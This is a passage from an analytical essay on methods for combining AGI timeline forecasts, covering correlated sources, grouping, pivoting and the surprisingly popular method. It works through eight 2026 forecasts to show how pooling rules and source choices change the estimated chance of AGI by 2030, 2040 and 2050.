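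These weights cut the standard deviation of the error from A's 2 years to 1.8. But if the true correlation were 0.3, the same weights would raise it to 2.6 years, so a wrong guess about the correlation could add more error than a right one would remove. Weights of zero or more are safer for pooling AGI forecasts. Negative weights on probabilities can also produce a result below 0% or above 100%.

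### Grouping sources and leaving some out

The simplest remedy is to group related sources, pool the forecasts within each group, and then pool the group results. In the example of nine related sources and one independent source, weighting the two groups equally came very close to the best possible result and required no estimate of ρ.

The analyst has to decide what counts as a group. In the example of five sources at 60% and one at 10%, treating the five as a single group gives an average of 35%. Splitting them into two groups gives 43%, splitting them into three gives 48%, and not grouping them gives 52%. People could reasonably defend any of these, so someone who wants a higher or lower answer can choose a grouping that produces it. Clarke's clusters of people whose AI views rest on similar assumptions could be a starting point, but they reflect one researcher's judgment in 2023.

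A group can also be weighted partly by its size. If the errors of the five sources have a correlation of 0.6, the group carries about as much information as 1.5 independent sources. Giving it 1.5 times the lone source's weight produces an average of about 40%. This again requires guessing the correlation ρ, but a wrong guess matters less here than in extremizing, since any value between 0 and 1 gives an average between 35% and 52%.

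Another common check is to remove one source at a time and see how much the pooled forecast changes. This can be badly misleading when sources overlap. Removing one of the five copies lowers the average only from 52% to 50%, because the other four still represent the same view. Removing the one dissenting source raises it to 60%. The test would therefore overstate the dissenting source's influence relative to that of the view repeated in the copies.

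The check works better if the analyst removes a whole group, or a piece of evidence that many sources use. Without the benchmark result, each of the three forecasters in the opening example would report 27%, and combining their private clues with the 20% baseline would give 46%. The benchmark therefore accounts for 31 of the correct forecast's 77 percentage points. A planner may find this more useful than the pooled number, because it shows how far the forecast would fall if the benchmark turned out to be meaningless. For AGI, the analyst could ask forecasters what they would say without METR's measurements.

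### Asking for independent impressions

To correct for deference, Clarke proposes that people say how they arrived at their timelines. One of the model answers in Clarke's post comes from someone who adopts Cotra's timelines because they believe Cotra has thought about the question the most. An analyst who hears that knows not to count the forecast as separate from Cotra's.

An analyst can sometimes reverse forecasters' shifts toward the group's view if they also report how far they moved, though few people could report this precisely. In an earlier example, three forecasters at 43%, 75% and 92% each moved halfway toward the group's average log odds and ended at 60%, 75% and 86%. Doubling a forecaster's reported log odds and subtracting the average recovers the original forecast. For the first forecaster, 2 × 0.41 − 1.10 = −0.28, which is 43%.

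It is better to collect people's independent impressions before they talk to each other. Fernandes (2026) finds in *Combining Combined Forecasts* that when experts exchange information before reporting, their forecasts become correlated, which changes how efficiently a pooled forecast uses their information even if nobody is biased. An early mistake can also spread. Emrik, the commenter on Clarke's post, quotes a 1998 laboratory study in which people followed each other's choices. Some groups settled on the wrong answer because the first few people happened to see misleading signals, and they kept to it even when better signals arrived later.

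Emrik also warns that people find it hard to keep the two kinds of forecast separate, and that the two blend over time. Someone who drops their own reasoning and adopts an expert's date may become more accurate, but then has no independent impression to report.

Independent impressions also don't solve the problem in the opening example. None of those three forecasters deferred to anyone, yet multiplying their updates still counted the benchmark three times. Any bias the forecasters shared at the start would also remain. In all three conditions of an experiment in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), groups whose members began with a stronger shared bias made larger prediction errors. The shared bias also led members to put more weight on what their peers thought. Asking for first impressions before discussion would prevent this added reliance on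 peers but wouldn't remove the original bias.

### Pooling the evidence instead of the conclusions

The most direct remedy is to ask forecasters for their evidence. The analyst lists each item once, gives it a Bayes factor and works out a single forecast. In the opening example, the list would contain the benchmark and three private clues, and the forecast would be 77%.

This also separates disagreement about what the evidence is from disagreement about what it means. Suppose the three forecasters put the benchmark's Bayes factor at 2, 4 and 8. After adding their private clues, they report 43%, 60% and 75%. The analyst can take the geometric mean of the three benchmark factors, which is 4, and multiply it by all three private Bayes factors, which still gives 77%. When people start from different priors, Dietrich and List similarly suggest taking the geometric mean of the priors and multiplying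 in the private evidence.

Items of evidence can overlap just as forecasters can. Neyman gives the example of a disease that 0.1% of people have and a test that is ten times likelier to come back positive in those who have it. One positive result raises the probability to about 1%. Five positive results would raise it to 99% if the tests were independent, but would leave it at about 1% if the tests always made the same mistakes. Someone who knew all the statistical relationships between the tests could calculate the right probability, but Neyman notes that people often lack the data. The same problem arises with AI benchmarks, revenue growth and programmers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, which may all reflect the same trend.

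When forecasts come from explicit models, an analyst can pool the inputs. Two teams that use the same model with different guesses about how fast algorithms improve could agree on one distribution for that rate and run the model once. Pooling inputs also exposes shared assumptions, such as the one about algorithmic progress in Cotra's and Davidson's models, so the analyst can correct each one once for all the forecasts that rely on it.

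Averaging inputs can give a different answer from averaging outputs. Suppose AGI needs 10 more units of progress, and two people expect 1 and 5 units a year. Their forecasts are 10 years and 2 years, which average to 6 years. Their average speed is 3 units a year, which gives a forecast of 3.3 years. Running the model with half the probability on each speed keeps both possibilities instead of replacing them with a compromise. Pooling inputs also works only for people who accept the same model, so it can't replace a mixture of forecasts when people disagree about which model is right.

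### Asking forecasters to predict each other

Probabilities alone can't show how much evidence people share. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes two yes-or-no questions on which ideal respondents vote in the same proportions and report the same confidence, even though the correct answer is "yes" to one and "no" to the other. The questions differ only in what everyone knew at the start and how strongly private clues point to each answer, and no formula can recover that from the votes and confidence levels.

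*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) proposes asking each person for their own estimate and a prediction of everyone else's average estimate. The method, called pivoting, uses the gap between the two to help separate shared from private information.

Suppose AGI is 10 years away, but the public evidence suggests 20. Each forecaster also has private information that is right on average, and gives it 40% of the weight and the public evidence 60%. The average forecast is then 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 years. Adding more forecasters doesn't help, because they all rely on the same misleading public evidence.

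Now each forecaster predicts the others' average. They know that the others also put 60% of their weight on the public figure of 20 years. They can't see the others' private information, so they use their own forecasts as the best guess of what that information suggests. The average prediction is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 16 = 18.4 years, which is 2.4 years closer to the public figure than the average forecast of 16 years. This gap shows that private information points to an earlier date, so the pooled forecast should move earlier.

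| Method | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 16 | 16 years |
| Minimal pivot | 16 − 2.4 | 13.6 years |
| Neutral pivot | 16 − 2 × 2.4 | 11.2 years |
| Full correction | 16 − 2.4/0.4 | 10 years |

An analyst needs to know the 40% to make the full correction, and normally doesn't. Palley and Soll's minimal pivot works without it by moving the average by exactly one gap, the smallest correction that could be right. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposes moving the average by two gaps.

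Rilling proves that, for a large crowd that fits the model, two gaps is the largest correction that never does worse than the simple average in expected squared error. If x is the weight of private information in the average forecast (here 0.4), a correction of k gaps leaves a fraction 1 − kx of the original bias. When k = 2, that fraction is always between −1 and 1, so the remaining error is never larger than the original, but with a larger k it can be.

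Rilling tested the methods on 12 existing data sets. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) for five of them.

| Task | Simple average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| Biased coins, everyone with private flips | 7.53 | 5.34 | 5.29 |
| Basketball winners, last 64 teams | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
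| Basketball winners, last 16 teams | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.423 |

Both pivots beat the simple average on all 12 data sets, and the neutral pivot was the best of seven methods on eight of them. On nine of the 12, a larger correction would have been better. The neutral pivot did poorly with crowds of about five people, because the gap between two averages of so few forecasts is mostly noise.

The basketball results matter most here because they are the only ones about competitive events rather than prices, coins or facts. Pivoting reduced the error in those results by at most 3%. It also affects probabilities differently from extremizing. In an online companion to their paper, Palley and Soll report that the minimal pivot helped most with coins whose chance of heads was close to 50% and least with coins close to 0% or 100%. They suspect that participants already believed coins are fair, which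 pulled both of their answers toward 50%.

A panel such as LEAP could easily add the second question. But LEAP publishes its results, so panelists could answer it by repeating the last published average. The gap would then measure how far opinion had moved since that survey. If the published average wait was 20 years and the new one is 16, the minimal pivot would give 12, which only extrapolates the trend. Pivoting also assumes that private information is right on average. If everyone's private reasoning relies on the same wrong theory of AI progress, pivoting can move the average in the wrong direction. It also needs a reasonably large group answering the same two questions, so it can correct the average within a panel but can't combine a survey, a platform and a few company leaders.

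### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues use the same second question to choose between answers. They ask people to vote and to predict how others will vote, then select whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because they know it is a large, historic city. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if it isn't the capital and 90% would if it is. Respondents don't know which is true, so on average they predict a "yes" vote somewhere between 60% and 90%. The actual "yes" vote is 60%, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

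Double counting also did damage in a study of real votes. Art professionals judged whether paintings were worth more than $30,000. Each professional knew that such prices are rare, so every vote included the same background fact. For a $100,000 painting, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, while the majority vote had only a 10% chance. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

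Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge.

Gains have been smaller for forecasts of future events. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered tests. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

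| Events and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all participants | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| The same games, top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US election races, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| The same races, top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

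The method had a small advantage among people who had shown their knowledge on a quiz, but it did worse than a majority vote (71.8% against 77.3%) among people who only called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics. A statistical model did better than the crowd every time.

For AGI, the method could at most pick the better answer, "yes" or "no", to a question such as "AGI by 2035?". Prelec and colleagues guarantee only that it picks the answer that best fits the respondents' evidence, which may be incomplete or misleading. A planner who needs to know whether the chance is 10% or 40% would get "no" in both cases.

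## What do the 2026 forecasts give under each rule?

Eight forecasts available in December 2026 give probabilities from 2% to 87% that AGI, or something close to it, will arrive by the end of 2030. Averaging the eight probabilities gives 36%, while the geometric mean of odds extremized by 1.73 gives 15%. The sources forecast different milestones, so neither figure is a new AGI forecast. But running the same inputs through every rule shows which choices change the answer most.

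### The eight sources

Two of the forecasts come from LEAP's April–May survey. The experts' 40% chance of AGI by 2050 is their 80% chance of AGI before 2100 multiplied by a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives before 2100, so it combines medians of separate answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the same 80% for superforecasters, with a median year of 2047. The superforecasters' row below uses the spread of the experts' curve.

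The ESPAI row uses the 2023 round's question about tasks. It interpolates between a 10% chance by 2027, which The Decoder reports, and the later points in Adamczewski's table. The row keeps the original figures. Removing the probability that researchers put on arrival in the three years since then would lower their chance by 2030 from 18% to 12%, which would probably make the row less accurate because researchers now expect advanced AI sooner, according to the 2024 round's subtitle.

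The Metaculus forecast used here combines the late-2026 median of 15 April 2030 with the spread of the mid-2026 snapshot. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update reported that Metaculus's AGI median on 4 September was February 2033, but didn't specify which question. Using that date instead would lower the Metaculus chance of AGI by 2030 from 56% to 37%, and the average of all eight sources from 36% to 34%.

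Daniel Kokotajlo's latest published curve, from August, gives a 23% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) by the end of 2027, with a median of November 2028. Another reader noticed that his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was a month later, although that milestone should come first. His carefully built curves are therefore slightly inconsistent, but the gap is too small to matter here.

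Ege Erdil's row combines the two forecasts that Patel reported in November: about a 20% chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. Full automation is probably the harder milestone, so the early part of his curve may be too high.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of "AI R&D parity" by the end of 2028 and a median of early 2031. Parity is the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to 2020-era AI. The median for TED-AI is about 3.5 years later than for parity. The table uses the TED-AI median, with the spread assumed to be the same as for parity.

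Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is the company insider. According to gentic.news' *Anthropic's Jack Clark*, an article labeled as AI-generated, he gives fully automated AI research about a 30% chance by the end of 2027 and at least 60% by the end of 2028. Although these two probabilities are second-hand, they are more useful here than the dates that most company leaders give.

Two other November forecasts are missing because they don't determine a curve. Paul Christiano's, which Mowshowitz reports, covers only one year, and Patel's own forecast includes no probability.

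| Source | Milestone | Forecast made | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Most panelists agree AGI exists | Apr–May 2026 | ~2% | ~22% | 40% |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | Apr–May 2026 | ~3% | ~26% | ~45% |
| ESPAI | Machines better at every task | Oct 2023 | ~18% | ~40% | ~53% |
| Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | Late 2026 | ~56% | ~86% | ~94% |
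| Kokotajlo | TED-AI | Aug 2026 | ~64% | ~84% | ~90% |
| Greenblatt | TED-AI | Spring 2026 | ~30% | ~69% | ~83% |
| Erdil | Expert-level AI, then full automation | Nov 2026 | ~29% | 50% | ~59% |
| Clark | Fully automated AI research | 2026 | ~87% | ~95% | ~95% |

"By 2030" means by the end of 2030. A tilde marks a value that depends on interpolation, extrapolation or an assumption, as 22 of the 24 values do.

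### One calculation in full

We fill each gap by assuming a lognormal curve through the two nearest known points. For Erdil, those points are 20% by the end of 2028, 2.1 years after his forecast, and 50% by the end of 2040, 14.1 years after it. The end of 2030 was 4.1 years after his forecast. The natural logarithms of 2.1, 14.1 and 4.1 are 0.74, 2.65 and 1.41, so the end of 2030 is 35% of the way from the first point to the second on a log scale.

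On the standard bell curve, a probability of 20% is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, and 50% is at the mean. Moving 35% of the way from −0.84 to 0 gives −0.55, which corresponds to a probability of 29%.

For LEAP, the interpolation uses the conditional curve, and the result is multiplied by 80%. Kokotajlo's 90% by 2050 is an assumption. His early-2026 curve for TED-AI reached 90% only after 2050, but his forecast has since moved earlier. Without this assumption, a lognormal curve through his two August points would give 84% by 2030 instead of 64%, and almost 100% by 2040.

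Clark's two probabilities create the same problem. Extending a curve through them, counting from mid-2026, gives 99.8% by 2040 and 99.99% by 2050, although he was talking only about the next few years. The table caps extrapolated values at 95%.

To pool the eight forecasts for 2030, convert each probability to log odds. In the order of the table, these are

−3.89, −3.48, −1.52, 0.24, 0.58, −0.85, −0.90 and 1.90.

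The log odds add up to −7.92, so their average is −0.99. Converting that back to a probability gives 1/(1 + e^0.99), or 27%. Extremizing the pool away from 50% multiplies −0.99 by 1.73, which gives −1.71, or a probability of 15%.

The ordinary average is (2 + 3 + 18 + 56 + 64 + 30 + 29 + 87)/8 = 36%. With eight sources, the median is the average of the middle two probabilities, 29% and 30%.

### The rules agree on the median year

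The grouped results below first combine related sources into five groups, then combine the groups with equal weight, using the same rule at both stages. The two LEAP panels form one group because they answered the same survey. Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and Clark form another, and ESPAI, Metaculus and Erdil each form their own.

The case for grouping the three individuals is fairly strong. The AI Futures Project explains that Kokotajlo partly deferred to Greenblatt and used survey data from Clark's company. Greenblatt also compares forecasts with Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, including in comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

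| | Eight sources: 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | Five groups: 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 36% | 59% | 70% | 33% | 57% | 68% |
| Median | 30% | 60% | 71% | 29% | 50% | 59% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 27% | 64% | 76% | 26% | 60% | 74% |
| The same, extremized by 1.73 | 15% | 73% | 88% | 14% | 67% | 86% |

When the eight sources count separately, all four rules reach 50% in 2037, using straight-line interpolation between the columns. The choice of rule matters more for earlier and later dates. The chance of AGI by 2030 is more than twice as high under the average as under the extremized pool, and the chance that AGI has not arrived by 2050 ranges from 12% to 30% across the rules.

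Extremizing causes most of that difference. The other three rules give results within nine points of each other for 2030 and within seven for 2050. As with the invented sources, extremizing lowers the probability of arrival at both ends of the timeline.

Grouping has little effect on the averages because it reduces the weight of both extremes, combining two late sources into one group and three early ones into another. It changes the 2050 median much more. Four of the eight sources give 59% or less for that year and the other four give 83% or more, so the median is 71%, which is 12 points from the nearest source. After grouping, three of the five groups give 59% or less, and the median drops to Erdil's 59%.

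A different grouping would change the averages more. Metaculus users can read everyone else's forecasts, so an analyst could reasonably put Metaculus in the same group as Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and Clark. That would lower the average for 2030 from 33% to 27%, and the geometric mean of odds from 26% to 20%.

### Removing sources

The next table goes back to the eight separate sources and shows the pooled forecast with each one left out in turn. The last two rows leave out a whole group.

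| Removed | Average, 2030 | Geometric mean of odds, 2030 | Average, 2050 | Geometric mean of odds, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | 27% | 70% | 76% |
| LEAP experts | 41% | 36% | 74% | 80% |
| LEAP superforecasters | 41% | 35% | 73% | 80% |
| ESPAI | 39% | 29% | 72% | 79% |
| Metaculus | 33% | 24% | 66% | 72% |
| Kokotajlo | 32% | 23% | 67% | 74% |
| Greenblatt | 37% | 27% | 68% | 75% |
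| Erdil | 37% | 27% | 71% | 78% |
| Clark | 29% | 20% | 66% | 71% |
| Both LEAP panels | 47% | 48% | 79% | 84% |
| Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and Clark | 22% | 13% | 58% | 63% |

Removing any single source changes the average for 2030 by at most seven percentage points, while removing a group changes it by 11 to 15. The average reaches 50% in early 2032 without LEAP and in late 2044 without the three individuals. The choice of sources therefore moves the median date by more than 12 years, while the choice of rule moves it by less than one year.

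For the chance of AGI by 2030, the choice of sources also matters more than the choice of rule, though extremizing has nearly as large an effect. The average ranges from 22% to 47% depending on which group is left out. With all eight sources included, the four rules give results from 15% to 36%.

The two LEAP panels, at 2% and 3%, have an especially strong effect on the geometric mean of odds. Removing them raises the pooled chance of AGI by 2030 from 27% to 48%. Neither panel published those numbers, which are extrapolations from dates in 2039 or later. They also describe the median panelist, which leaves out the minority who expect AGI soon. LEAP's experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 an average chance of 23%. That was a different question, but their answer suggests that the average of their own probabilities for AGI could be well above 2%.

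The insider affects the plain average more than any other single source. Replacing Clark with Dario Amodei would lower the average for 2030 to between 31% and 34%. Amodei's forecast of 90% within ten years implies a 44% chance by 2030 with the narrower of the two curves fitted to it earlier, and 71% with the wider one.

Using an older forecast from the same person can also change the result. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's January 2026 median for TED-AI as December 2030, two years later than his August median. Using the January forecast instead would lower the chance he gives of arrival by 2030 from 64% to 50%, and the average of all eight sources by about two points. By late November he expected superintelligence in 2027, so even the August curve probably understates the chance he now gives.

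### How much of the disagreement is about milestones?

Changing a source also changes the milestone, so the removal test can't separate their effects. Forecasters who gave numbers for more than one milestone allow a cleaner comparison.

Greenblatt's forecasts imply a 48% chance of AI R&D parity by 2030 and a 30% chance of TED-AI by then. ESPAI gives an 18% chance that machines will be better at every task by 2030. The Decoder reports a 10% chance that every occupation will be automated by 2037, which extrapolates to only about 4% by 2030.

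Clark's milestone is also easier than TED-AI. Greenblatt estimates a median of about 1.75 years between AI R&D parity and TED-AI, if parity comes before 2035. This is half the 3.5 years between Greenblatt's median dates for the two milestones, partly because the wait for parity and the wait from parity to TED-AI each have a small chance of being very long. That pushes the median of the total wait later than the sum of the two medians. Moving Clark's curve 1.75 years later, as a rough conversion to TED-AI, lowers his probability of arrival by 2030 from 87% to 65%.

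Using ESPAI's occupation question and the later curve for Clark lowers the average for 2030 from 36% to 32% and the geometric mean of odds from 27% to 20%. This changes the results more than the original grouping does, but less than removing a group of sources does.

LEAP's definition, by contrast, lowers its forecasts, because it requires most panelists to recognize AGI. If they do so three years after AGI arrives, LEAP's forecasts imply that the chance of AGI existing by 2030 is about 7% according to experts and 9% according to superforecasters. Using these figures raises the average of all the forecasts only from 36% to 38%, but raises the geometric mean of odds from 27% to 34%.

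The forecasts also make different assumptions about policy. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, and Greenblatt's mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow it down. If there were a 25% chance of a slowdown, and a slowdown would cut Kokotajlo's probability of TED-AI by 2030 to 20%, his unconditional probability would be 53%, and the average of the eight sources would fall by a little over one percentage point.

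Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, though. 80,000 Hours compares two groups of successful forecasters who used the same definition as Metaculus. In 2022, the median forecast of 33 superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety gave about a 28% chance by 2030. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts may explain some of that 18-year difference. Samotsvety's members had also engaged much more deeply with AI than the superforecasters had.

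Even if all the forecasts used the same milestone, the pooled probability for 2050 would still depend on how an analyst fills in the missing tails. Removing the 95% cap on Clark's forecast raises the average for 2050 by less than one percentage point, but it raises the geometric mean of odds from 76% to 88%. Extremizing with the cap in place also gives 88%.
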